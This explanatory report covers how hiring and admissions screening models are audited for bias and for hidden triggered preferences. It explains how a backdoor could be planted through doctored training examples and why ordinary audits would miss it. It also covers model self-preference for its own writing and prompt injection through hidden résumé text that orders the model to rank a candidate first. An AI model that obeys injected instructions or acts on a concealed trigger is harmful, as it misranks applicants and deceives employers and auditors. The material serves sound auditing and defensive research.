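# Testing hiring and admissions models for hidden triggered preferences

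## How automated screening works and how it is tested for bias

Automated screening uses software to sort job or university applications before a person reads them, or in place of a human reader. The software, called a screening model, scores, ranks or filters applications. It can be anything from a list of keywords to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Because a low score can get an application rejected before anyone sees it, researchers and regulators have spent years checking such software for bias against women, ethnic minorities, older applicants and disabled people.

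Tests for bias in automated screening rely mostly on two methods. In a correspondence test, which comes from labour economics, a researcher submits matched applications that differ in a chosen detail, such as the name, and compares the responses. Disparate-impact statistics, which come from employment law, compare the rates at which different groups of real applicants get through. Both methods are used to find preferences that affect a large share of applicants. But a model might treat almost everyone alike and give a large advantage to the few people whose applications mention a particular phrase or club. It is much less clear that either method would detect such a preference. That depends partly on how screening works in practice and who can inspect the system.

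### From application to interview

Automated screening starts before anyone applies, when someone turns the employer's request into a list of criteria. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment software, describes an invented search for a "senior retrieval engineer", someone who builds search systems. The request becomes a firm criterion (experience with such systems in production), a preference (multilingual work) and an open question about location. If the software treats the preference as a requirement, it will exclude people the employer would have interviewed.

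The applicant then uploads a résumé, and a parser converts the file into text and sorts it into fields for jobs, dates, degrees, skills and activities. Some systems also remove personal information at this stage. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a pipeline in which parsing masks personal details and puts the résumé into a standard format before any model scores it. Any information the parser drops or garbles is lost to the later stages. According to Zhao and Wei, scanning errors and rare job titles can cause a qualified person to be dropped from the pool.

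Hard filters, such as the right to work in the country, usually come next. An applicant who doesn't mention a work permit may still have one, so Zhao and Wei want the software to record "unknown" until there is evidence either way. They also warn against combining such a filter with other criteria in a single overall score, because nobody can then see that the filter decided the outcome.

Then the model scores what is left. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes how scoring methods have changed. Early systems measured the weighted overlap of keywords between résumé and job description. Later ones used pretrained language models such as Google's BERT, which turn text into numbers that reflect context, so a résumé can match a job without repeating its exact words. In some recent systems, a single large language model follows a written prompt to extract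 the facts and produce the rating in one step. An auditor can read a keyword list and its weights directly, but a large language model has billions of numerical weights, none of them labelled with the name of a school or a club.

A score affects an applicant only when the employer applies a cut-off. The employer might pass everyone with 70 points or more, or it might pass the top 50 applicants whatever they scored. Under the top-50 rule, moving one applicant into the top 50 pushes another out. Large platforms score applicants and apply a cut-off several times. Zhao and Wei cite LinkedIn's 2017 account of its own system, in which each successive ranking model uses more computation and ranks a smaller pool. A candidate removed by an early, cruder model never reaches the better ones that follow.

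Last, a recruiter opens the shortlist and decides whom to interview, though how much this person really decides varies. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, concluded that many of them probably make some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding can't give a rate for the whole country. It may understate the problem, since employers with something to hide had no reason to come forward. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) highlighted a related finding from the same work, that many employers do not acknowledge that they use automated decision-making.

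### Developer, vendor and employer

Several companies often contribute to the screening software. A developer trains a general-purpose language model. A vendor, the company that supplies the screening model to an employer or university, builds a product around the language model by adding the parser, the scoring instructions, the interface recruiters see and perhaps some extra training on hiring data. The employer buys the product and chooses the criteria, filters and cut-off. Other firms may supply individual parts.

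*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes what each party can do and what it can't see. Vendors design the algorithms but know little about how their tools behave at a particular employer. Employers choose the vendor and the settings and carry the legal liability, but they often receive a high-level summary instead of the detailed documentation they need. Applicants can complain or contest a decision but don't know how the software scored them. Outside auditors have limited access to the systems and the training data. Vendors also update parsers and retrain models, and employers change thresholds, so a check done in January may not apply to the system in use in June.

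Bias can therefore come from the way components are combined. A parser that works equally well for everyone on its own might still contribute to discrimination once a vendor joins it to a certain ranking algorithm and an employer picks a certain threshold. Sharma and Molamohammadi also argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all the parties cooperated. That seems too strong, since they reviewed literature and regulations but did not try to audit a product. A cooperative employer could run test applications through its live system and record the results, which would show quite a lot about the system as a whole, though not which part was responsible for any bias.

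An auditor with black-box access to a model can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal computations. An employer that rents a screening product over the internet may have only black-box access to the model that rejects applicants on its behalf. The vendor may also have only black-box access if another company developed the model.

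Because the work is divided, a concealed preference could be in the developer's model, in the vendor's extra training or scoring instructions, or in a rule that someone at the employer typed into a settings page. The other parties might not notice it.

### How many employers use it

There is no single good estimate of how common automated screening is, and published figures differ widely. Official statistics are the most careful, but they mostly cover AI in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of US firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms use AI more. Comparisons with earlier figures need care because in November 2025 the Bureau switched from asking about AI in "producing goods or services" to asking about any business function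 (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the European Union, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

For hiring itself, the available figures come from professional bodies and commercial polls. SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, reported in *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026) that 46% of organizations expected to use AI somewhere in human resources that year. SHRM put AI adoption at 60% among employers with 5,000 or more staff. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27% of organizations, but "recruiting" includes writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews, so the share that screens applications with AI must be somewhat below 27%.

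Polls of individual recruiters give higher headline figures, but these include uses of AI other than screening. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume Genius, a résumé-writing company. 79% said their company used AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% said it used AI to screen or rank applications. Gentle's *AI CV screening risks keeping women out of the workplace* (2026) reports a similar gap in a British survey of nearly 500 recruiters by the job board CV-Library, in which 83% used AI to make hiring faster or more efficient and 21% used it to screen CVs. *Resourcing and talent planning 2026* (2026), from CIPD, the UK's professional body for human resources, describes the adoption of many recruitment technologies as "fairly limited".

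Probably between a fifth and a third of recruiters in these two countries work with AI screening, though the upper figure comes from a poll by a company that sells résumés. The share of applications screened by a model is probably higher than the share of employers that use one, because big employers adopt AI more often and attract more applicants. Employers also face pressure to automate screening, since 58% of those in the CIPD survey reported a rise in applications from unsuitable candidates. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) attributes the vast majority of rejections to AI filtering, which is hard to reconcile with the lower adoption figures in surveys unless the employers with the most applicants do most of the filtering.

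### Ways of looking for bias

In a correspondence test, or paired-résumé audit, the tester sends employers pairs of invented résumés with the same experience and grades but different names, one suggesting a white applicant and the other a Black applicant. If employers answer one version more often over many pairs, the name is the likely reason. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* recounts the best-known example, in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan found in 2004 that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African American names. The method carries over fairly well to software, because a tester with access can submit thousands of pairs and compare the scores directly. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) argues that existing fairness toolkits expect data from a real population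 of applicants and don't handle matched pairs, so it combines generating the pairs with analyzing them statistically. In every version, the tester has to decide beforehand which detail to vary.

Disparate-impact statistics use the outcomes of real applicants rather than invented ones. Disparate impact is the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice is unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification. (Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected trait.) To test for disparate impact, an analyst calculates the share of each group that got through and divides it by the share for the most successful group. The result is the impact ratio, and a US guideline called the four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible disparate impact. The analyst needs to know which group each applicant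 belongs to, but not how the model works.

Computer scientists worry about a different problem, usually called a backdoor, in which a model's behaviour changes when a cue appears. Someone training a model can add a small number of doctored examples to the ordinary ones, all containing the same unusual phrase and all labelled with the answer that person wants. The trained model then behaves normally on ordinary inputs but shows the planted behaviour whenever the phrase appears. A cruder version needs no training, only a line of code that adds points. A single word can also change a score without anyone planning it. In 2018, press reports revealed that an Amazon résumé-ranking model had learned in training to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". That word was common enough to affect a great many applicants, which makes such a fault much easier to find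 than one triggered by a rare cue.

### The student society

Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications a year for its graduate jobs. A screening model scores each from 0 to 100, and every applicant who scores 70 or more goes on to a recruiter. Without any hidden preference, 2,000 applicants would pass. But the model adds 25 points whenever a résumé names the Orrery Society, a tiny astronomy club at one university that five applicants a year mention.

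The society's name is the trigger, the feature that switches the preference on (the next section gives an exact definition). The club's members are the beneficiary, the group the preference is meant to help. The prevalence, or share of applications containing the trigger, is five in 10,000. This arrangement is triggered favoritism, a hidden preference that raises an applicant's result when the trigger is present and has almost no effect otherwise. The case is only an illustration, and there seems to be no public evidence of a planted preference like this in a commercial screening product.

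If one of the five members would have passed anyway and the bonus lifts the other four above the cutoff, the company sends 2,004 people to its recruiters instead of 2,000, and the pass rate rises from 20% to 20.04%. If the bonus is a separate rule in the code, the other 9,995 applicants get the same scores they would have had without it. If someone trained it into the model, there might be small side effects, but a competent saboteur would check for those.

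The ordinary checks would probably miss this bonus. The vendor compares the model's scores with recruiters' own ratings on a sample of 2,000 old applications. On average, one of them mentions the society, and a single unusually high score looks like noise. An economist runs a correspondence test with different names on matched résumés. None of the résumés mentions the society, so the bonus is never triggered. Even if the economist had listed the society, both résumés in a pair would gain 25 points, and the difference between them would usually still be zero. An analyst computes impact ratios for men and women. With 5,000 applicants of each sex, equal pass rates before the bonus and five male members, the ratio falls from 1 to about 0.996, well above 0.8.

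The people involved are not much better placed to notice anything wrong. Over a year, recruiters see four extra candidates with high scores, who may be slightly disappointing. If the cut-off is a fixed score, rejected applicants lose nothing. If the company instead takes the top 2,000, the four applicants who would have been just above the line lose their places, but they may have nothing in common that would make them suspicious. A rejected applicant who sued might get the vendor's records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and data from the other, but she would first need a reason to sue.

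More testing helps only if some of the test applications contain the trigger. Because the trigger is so rare, a random sample has low statistical power, which is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. But the effect is large. Anyone who already suspected that the Orrery Society was the trigger could submit the same résumé with and without the club and see a 25-point gap.

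## What triggered favoritism is

The Orrery Society bonus is a clear case of triggered favoritism. A general definition must also cover less obvious cases and exclude the many rare details that an employer is right to reward.

### A formal definition

Let x be an application without the trigger t, and let x+t be the same application with the trigger added. The screening model gives them the scores f(x) and f(x+t). Let g be an honest model, meaning one that scores applications only on criteria relevant to the job. A triggered preference then looks like this:

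- f(x+t) − f(x) is large, so adding the trigger raises the score a lot.
- f(x) ≈ g(x), so applications without the trigger get the scores an honest model would give them.
- g(x+t) ≈ g(x), so an honest model would ignore the trigger.

Whether a bonus counts as large depends on the cut-off. With a pass mark of 70, a 25-point bonus passes anyone who would otherwise have scored between 45 and 69, but someone who would have scored 30 still fails. If five applications in 10,000 contain the trigger, the bonus raises the average score by at most 0.0125 points.

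With a large language model, f(x) has to mean an average over repeated runs, because the same application can get a different score each time. *Humanless Resources?*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in July 2026, reported this after tests of two commercial recruitment platforms. A gap of a few points on a single run may therefore mean nothing.

### Are all the conditions needed?

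Under the formulas, the preference must act when the trigger is present and almost never otherwise, and it must be unrelated to merit. Triggered favoritism must also be concealed, which no formula about scores can express.

The preference passes ordinary quality checks because it is conditional, so the model scores everyone else normally. If a model favoured the Orrery Society but scored everyone else erratically, it would soon disagree with the recruiters' ratings, and the vendor would investigate. A postcode is usually not a trigger, because every applicant has one and a model that uses postcodes will slightly raise or lower many scores. The postcode may act as a proxy, a detail that stands in for something else, such as race or income, and impact ratios have a fair chance of exposing that. However, a postcode shared by only a dozen households would be a trigger if the model gave a bonus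 for that postcode alone.

The formulas don't require the trigger to be rare. A hidden bonus for male first names fits them too, though a correspondence test would find it quickly. Rarity depends on who applies. The Orrery Society might appear in five applications out of 10,000 at one company and in one out of 20 at a company next door to the university, even if both use the same software.

Without the irrelevance condition, the definition would take in every unusual qualification, including a rare surgical certificate at a hospital that needs it. Relevance also comes in degrees. A planetarium might reasonably give three points for membership of an astronomy club. If its model gives 25, the unexplained part is 22 points, or in general:

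[f(x+t) − f(x)] − [g(x+t) − g(x)]

Nobody has direct access to g, so an auditor has to estimate it from the job description or from human ratings. Someone defending the bonus can nearly always think of a reason why the detail matters.

Whether a preference is concealed depends on what people know. Suppose an employer announces that candidates recommended by its staff get ten extra points. The bonus depends on a cue and may have little to do with merit. Even if it is unfair, it isn't triggered favoritism, because anyone can read the rule and object to it. A later section covers whether such a rule is lawful. If referrals from one manager secretly earned 25 points, the undisclosed 15 would be triggered favoritism. Test applications could measure the 25 points, but they couldn't show who knew about them. A vendor might hide the rule from the employer, or the employer might know about it and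 hide it from applicants.

### Types of trigger

The simplest trigger is a short phrase, such as the club's name, or a single token, which is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit.

A trigger that combines several details is harder to find than a single detail. A model might give the bonus only when an application lists fencing as a hobby, includes a degree from 2019 and mentions Lisbon. If each detail appears in one application in 20, independently of the others, all three appear together in one in 8,000. There are also far more combinations to check than single details, since a list of 1,000 yes-or-no details contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three.

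A cue might also work for only one group, so that the club's name raises men's scores and leaves women's unchanged. In *BadFair*, Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) built triggers like this into laboratory text classifiers. A tester who tried the right phrase only on the other group's résumés would see no effect and rule the phrase out.

Finally, the trigger may be outside the application. The score is then f(x, c), where c is the context, such as the employer, the vacancy or the date. A model might add points only for one employer's vacancies in the last week of September, and an auditor who tests a copy in March would find nothing wrong. Because ordinary software also gives identical CVs different scores, the auditor would have to repeat the test many times in each context to tell a trigger from noise. A date alone would help everyone who applied that week, though, so anyone wanting to favour a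 particular person would have to tell that person when to apply or add a second cue.

### Planted and accidental preferences

The formulas apply whether or not anyone intended the preference. Someone may have planted it, or the model may have picked it up in training, as Amazon's did when it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". An accidental preference still favors some applicants, but they are not beneficiaries in the strict sense, because nobody meant to help them.

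The cleanest way to tell a planted preference from an accidental one would be to compare the product with a copy built from the same data and instructions, but with nothing planted. The copy would still have an accidental preference but not a planted one. Auditors will rarely have such a copy, so they would need training data, code, change logs or messages between the people involved.

Scores alone give at most a hint about whether a preference was planted deliberately. An accidental preference for the Orrery Society would probably extend to other astronomy clubs, because language models tend to treat similar phrases alike, whereas a rule in the code could apply only to the exact name. But a preference that someone trained into the model might also extend to similar clubs.

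### Models that favour their own writing

The best-studied accidental preference in this area is self-preference, the tendency of a language model to rate text it wrote above text from other sources. This matters for hiring because applicants use language models to write applications and employers use them to score those applications. An applicant who happens to use the same model as the employer may get an advantage without either of them knowing.

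Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, began with 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were in wide use. Nine models each wrote a new version of the summary at the top of every résumé, using the candidate's real jobs, degrees and skills. The researchers then showed each model its own summary and the human one, in random order, and asked which was stronger.

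Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4o chose its own about 99% of the time. Since the models might write better summaries, the researchers adjusted for length, tone, vocabulary and closeness to the rest of the résumé. After the adjustment, six models still chose their own text over the human's in roughly 83% to 91% of comparisons, a gap of 67 to 82 percentage points. The three smallest models showed much weaker effects or none.

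The pattern was less consistent when both summaries came from AI. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own by 18.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool held two résumés for each of five candidates, one with the human summary and one with the evaluating model's, and the model picked four of the ten. By the study's measure, résumés with the model's own text were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the biggest gaps in sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the adjusted gap from 82 points to 61 for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for LLaMA-3.3-70B. A majority vote with two small models cut it to 30 for GPT-4o and 23 for LLaMA. However, small models that barely distinguish between the two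 versions may also be poor at judging résumés.

These figures probably overstate what would happen at a real employer. In the main experiment, the model had to choose between two short texts about the same person, without the rest of the résumé, so a slight preference could decide nearly every comparison.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested conditions closer to ordinary screening and found much smaller effects. They used ten job advertisements, with 50 real CVs for each, and had eleven models write a cover letter for every candidate. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 based on the CV, the letter or both, for a total of 414,000 evaluations. With both documents available, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above the average score it gave across all the writers. The difference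 was 0.19 for GPT-5-mini and 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no self-preference.

The evaluators also shared some preferences. They consistently ranked letters from the two models small enough to run on a laptop near the bottom. To test how this could affect a shortlist, the researchers gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters from one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst pairing, about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the mismatch. About two more would have lost their places even if everyone had used the same model. None of the candidates had actually applied for these jobs, and real applicants might have given the model more information.

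Pagan and colleagues traced most of the pattern to measurable features of style, especially how closely a letter followed the wording of the advertisement and how easy it was to read. So the trigger, if that's the right word, is a set of stylistic features that appear to different degrees in the writing of several models.

It is harder to tell whether the preference is irrelevant to merit. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may score its own text highly because the text is good, and recommends subtracting a separate estimate of quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) add in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it. They compared a model's votes for its own inferior answers with its votes for equally inferior answers from other models. On one set of general requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave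 its own inferior answers 39% of its vote, but only about seven percentage points were specific to its own work. When they applied this comparison to four earlier studies, about half the results lost statistical significance.

None of those tasks involved hiring. Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to judge some of the summaries, and the models chose their own even where the people preferred the human-written version. Privacy International found that real products gave generic AI-written CVs higher scores than human-written ones, even though the AI versions left out obvious information. A preference for AI text over human text therefore seems fairly well established, but the evidence that models favour their own text over another model's is much weaker.

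Self-preference isn't a good match for the Orrery Society case, because AI-written applications are common and nobody needs to be hiding anything. But a demographic audit would miss it too, because such an audit sorts applicants by sex, race or age, and employers don't usually know which tool wrote a cover letter. Pagan and colleagues note that people who can't pay for the better models are probably poorer on average, but such people are not a legally protected group.

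### Hidden instructions from applicants

Some applicants put text in their résumés that a recruiter can't see, such as white letters on a white page, hoping the software will read it. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text that a model should treat as data influences it like a command. It appears to meet every condition for triggered favoritism, because the hidden text raises the score, gives no true information about the applicant's ability, and is invisible to the recruiter.

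The difference is that the favour comes from the applicant, who, as *ResumeShield* (2026) stresses, controls the entire document. Nobody at the vendor or employer wanted this person to win, and the same trick would work on a clean copy of the product. Anyone can also use the trick, whereas a planted trigger can be limited to people who already belong to a certain club.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for hidden text and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. More than 90% of these contained hidden skills, experience or other professional details instead of instructions. Manual checks suggested that about one flagged résumé in seven was a false alarm. In the dataset going back to 2019, the share of flagged résumés reached about 1.2% in 2024 and fell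 to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The researchers did not measure whether the hidden text got anyone an interview.

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten equally experienced candidates for an IT support job. When one résumé included a sentence ordering the model to rate that candidate above everyone else, the résumé rose about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and about two with GPT-4o-mini. The advantage shrank as more candidates used the sentence, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it had nearly vanished when eight in ten did. An auditor investigating surprisingly high scores should check for hidden text first, since its effect could easily look like a planted preference.

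### Known cases

There seems to be no documented case of anyone planting a hidden bonus in a deployed hiring tool. In experiments, researchers have deliberately built models with hidden preferences, including one with a secret loyalty that a later section describes.

The nearest real case involved a rule for rejecting people. In 2022, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued the online tutoring company iTutorGroup, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc.*, the case began with a woman whose application the software rejected automatically. She applied again with a more recent birth date and got an interview. HR Dive reports that the rest of her information was identical, so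 she had in effect run a correspondence test with one pair of applications. The company denied the allegations and settled for $365,000 in 2023.

That alleged rule was much easier to discover than the Orrery Society bonus would be. Age is an obvious thing to suspect, and the rule affected more than 200 people who each had a reason to complain, while someone who gains from a hidden bonus has no reason to report it.

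The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because hardly anyone has been able to look. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analyzed 4 million applications to 156 employers, and they say they are the only group to have independently studied deployed hiring algorithms at scale. They looked for racial disparities and for people whom the algorithms rejected everywhere they applied. Neither search would be likely to detect a bonus for a club that five applicants a year mention.

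## The correspondence test: what it measures and where it errs

The woman who applied twice to iTutorGroup changed one detail and got a different answer. A difference within a single pair of applications can also be due to chance, so a correspondence test repeats the comparison hundreds or thousands of times and reports the average difference.

### The average effect of one signal

Let Y be the response to an application. It might be 1 for a callback and 0 for silence, or it might be a score. Y(A) is the response when the application carries one version of a signal, such as a white-sounding name. Y(B) is the response when it carries the other version and everything else stays the same. The test estimates:

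average of [Y(A) − Y(B)]

The average covers the applications and employers in the study, so it depends partly on which applications the tester sends. If a name matters only for weak résumés, a tester who sends only strong ones will find no effect.

Testers cannot observe how a human recruiter would respond to the same résumé under two names, because the recruiter would notice the duplicate. Instead, they write several comparable résumés and randomly assign names to them. One résumé may be slightly better than another, but over many vacancies the better one carries each kind of name about equally often, so the difference in quality averages out. Most testers also send résumés with both kinds of name to the same vacancy. Some employers call back nearly everyone and others call nobody, and comparing responses within one vacancy removes that difference.

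### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, starting in July 2001. The jobs were in sales, clerical work, administration and customer service. The researchers adapted real résumés from job sites, using Boston résumés as templates for Chicago and Chicago résumés for Boston, and swapped in local schools and employers. They answered most advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each quality level, they randomly assigned an African American name to one résumé and a white name to the other.

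The names had to signal race clearly. Bertrand and Mullainathan searched the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 for names that were much more frequent in one racial group than in the other. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, to guess the person's race. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people didn't recognize them as African American names, even though they were distinctively so in the birth records.

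Résumés with white names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African American names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. This is the 50% advantage mentioned in the first section. An extra year of work experience added about 0.4 points, so a white name raised the callback rate roughly as much as eight more years of experience. Stronger résumés raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African American names.

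The results for individual employers are much harder to interpret. About 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks. White names received more callbacks for 8.4% of the advertisements, and African American names received more for 3.5%. With four résumés per job and few callbacks, chance will produce some results in each direction, so we can't conclude that 3.5% of employers prefer Black applicants.

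Bertrand and Mullainathan list several weaknesses in their study. They measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. Newspaper advertisements are only one way to find work, and some recruiters may not have noticed the names. A name might suggest social class as well as race, though callback rates for individual names had little relationship with the education of mothers who gave their children those names.

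Bertrand and Mullainathan decided against signalling race through membership of a minority organization because an affiliation may convey more than race. An auditor investigating the Orrery Society can't avoid this problem, since the trigger is itself an affiliation. Listing the society also indicates that the applicant went to a certain university, likes astronomy and joins clubs, and a model with no hidden preference might give a slightly higher score for any of these. It would be better to compare the society with a similar club than with a blank line.

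### Equal averages, unequal spreads

In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised an objection about applicant characteristics that matter to an employer but don't appear on the résumé. The objection applies even to a perfectly run test.

Suppose two groups, A and B, have identical test résumés. Employers' judgments of overall quality average 0 for both groups, but the part of quality that the résumés don't show varies more in group B. The standard deviation of overall quality is 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B. Every employer calls back anyone above 1. If quality follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, about 16% of group A and 25% of group B pass. The test will show a nine-percentage-point advantage for group B, although every employer applied the same standard to both groups.

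The direction of the error depends on how good the test résumés are. If they are strong enough that the cut-off lies one unit below the average, about 84% of group A and 75% of group B pass, so the apparent preference reverses. If the cut-off is at the average, half of each group passes and the error disappears. A tester would need to know where the invented résumés stand relative to the employer's cut-off, which people outside the company usually don't know.

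The labour economist David Neumark published a way to correct for this in his 2012 paper *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. He first confirmed the problem with simulated data, using the same two spreads, 2,000 applicants per group and no discrimination. The usual analysis still showed discrimination against one group or the other, depending on the quality of the résumés.

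His model gives each group a pass rate of:

Φ[(q + γ − c) / σ]

Here q is the quality visible on the résumé, c is the cut-off, σ is the spread of the hidden part, and Φ converts the result into a share of the normal curve. The term γ is the penalty or bonus that employers attach to the group itself, which the tester wants to measure. If all the résumés are of the same quality, the data can't show whether a low pass rate comes from γ or from σ.

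Neumark's solution is to send résumés of different quality. In the example above, suppose a better résumé adds 0.5 to visible quality, raising group A's pass rate from 16% to 31% and group B's from 25% to 37%. On the normal curve, group A moves by 0.5 standard deviations and group B by 0.33. The same improvement moves group A 1.5 times as far, so group B's spread must be 1.5 times as large as group A's. Once the analyst allows for this, both groups face the same cut-off, and γ is zero.

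The method assumes that employers value a better résumé equally in both groups. An employer who discounts degrees held by Black applicants would violate that assumption. If the résumés vary in several ways, the analyst can partly check it, because the effects of experience, honours and language skills should all have the same ratio between the groups. The method also assumes that applicants' unobserved qualities follow a particular distribution, such as the normal distribution.

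Bertrand and Mullainathan had varied résumé quality for other reasons, so Neumark could apply the correction to their data. Because résumé quality made less difference for African American names, the estimated spread was larger for Black applicants, about 1.26 times that for white applicants when he included all the résumé and neighbourhood details. The estimated gap due to race itself grew from 3 points to 7, but its standard error grew from 0.6 points to 4, and the data were consistent with equal spreads.

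### How many findings survive the correction

Since 2000, researchers have run more than 80 field experiments on discrimination in jobs and housing, in 23 countries, and nearly all found discrimination against minorities. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich reanalyzed the ten that had the variation in quality that the correction needs. All 13 estimates from the six labour-market studies had originally shown discrimination, but only six still did after the correction. The estimates from the four housing studies all still showed discrimination.

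The loss of seven of the 13 estimates is less serious than it sounds, because some of them hardly changed and only became less precise. In a Canadian study, applicants with Pakistani names were 7.3 percentage points less likely to get a callback. The corrected figure is 7.6 points, but the standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8, so the result is no longer statistically significant. This loss of precision gives no reason to think the original finding was wrong.

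Other estimates did change direction. A Belgian study had found that Turkish names reduced callbacks by 8.2 points, and the correction turned this into an advantage of 4.4 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In Malaysia, a 15-point disadvantage for Malay applicants compared with Chinese ones became a 24-point advantage. That result requires the hidden quality of Malay applicants to vary only 11% as much as that of Chinese applicants, which is hard to believe. This might mean the model doesn't fit the Malaysian data, even though the statistical checks didn't reject it.

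Neumark and Rich suggest that the housing results held up because a landlord mostly wants to know whether the tenant can pay, and the application shows that. An employer has to guess at much more. If they are right, the objection should weaken as applications include more of what the decision-maker wants to know.

### When the auditor can see the score

A screening model that scores a document has no information about the applicant beyond its input. An auditor with access to the scores can submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name, and subtract one score from the other. The auditor doesn't need to randomize over similar résumés.

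Measuring a continuous outcome removes most of the Heckman-Siegelman problem. Neumark notes that the task is simpler with such an outcome, for example the price a garage quotes for a repair. In his equations, a continuous response that rises in step with expected quality depends on the group averages and not on the spreads. The spreads matter only once a cut-off turns the response into yes or no. He also had to add an assumption, such as random errors about what employers can't see, to explain why employers would disagree about equivalent paper résumés. With software, an auditor can measure the random variation by running the same résumé repeatedly.

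Part of the objection applies again if the auditor can see only whether an application passed. The Orrery Society bonus changes the outcome only for résumés that would otherwise score between 45 and 69. An auditor who tested only résumés outside that range would see no effect, even with the right trigger in every pair. The test résumés therefore need to include some that would fall just short of the pass mark without the bonus.

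Random variation in the scores can also matter. A model might give the same résumé an average score of 60 under either name, but with a standard deviation of 5 for one name and 7.5 for the other. With a pass mark of 65, about 16% of runs pass under the first name and 25% under the second. These percentages are the same as before, but here the gap is a real feature of the product, and applicants with that résumé would experience it. An auditor who compared only average scores would miss it. It would make sense to report both the difference in average scores and the difference in pass rates at the employer's actual pass mark.

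A model can also learn the problem from its training data. Suppose a vendor trained it to predict whether past recruiters would call someone back, and those recruiters behaved as Heckman and Siegelman described. The model's score would then be an estimated pass rate, and it could favour one group among weak résumés and the other among strong ones. The auditor would measure the effect correctly for each résumé, but the average effect would depend on the mix of weak and strong résumés tested, so the test résumés should resemble those the employer receives.

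### Employers that favour opposite sexes

An average can also hide differences between employers. Kline, Rose and Walters seem to have run the largest test of this kind in the United States so far, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. Starting in late 2019, they sent over 83,000 applications to 108 employers, nearly all Fortune 500 companies or their subsidiaries. They aimed to cover 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and to send each vacancy four pairs of applications. Every pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Software assigned sex, age and other details at random.

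Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, but the gap varied a lot between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, but the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies. If half the companies favoured men by 2.7 points and the other half favoured women by 2.7 points, the average would be zero even though every company discriminated. In the real data, clothing retailers tended to favour women, and some wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men.

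Measurement error would create some spread in the 108 measured gaps even if all the companies behaved identically, so Kline and colleagues subtracted the spread that error alone would produce. As a check, they tested whether a company's gap in one round of applications predicted its gap in other rounds. It did for race and sex, so the differences between companies were not just noise.

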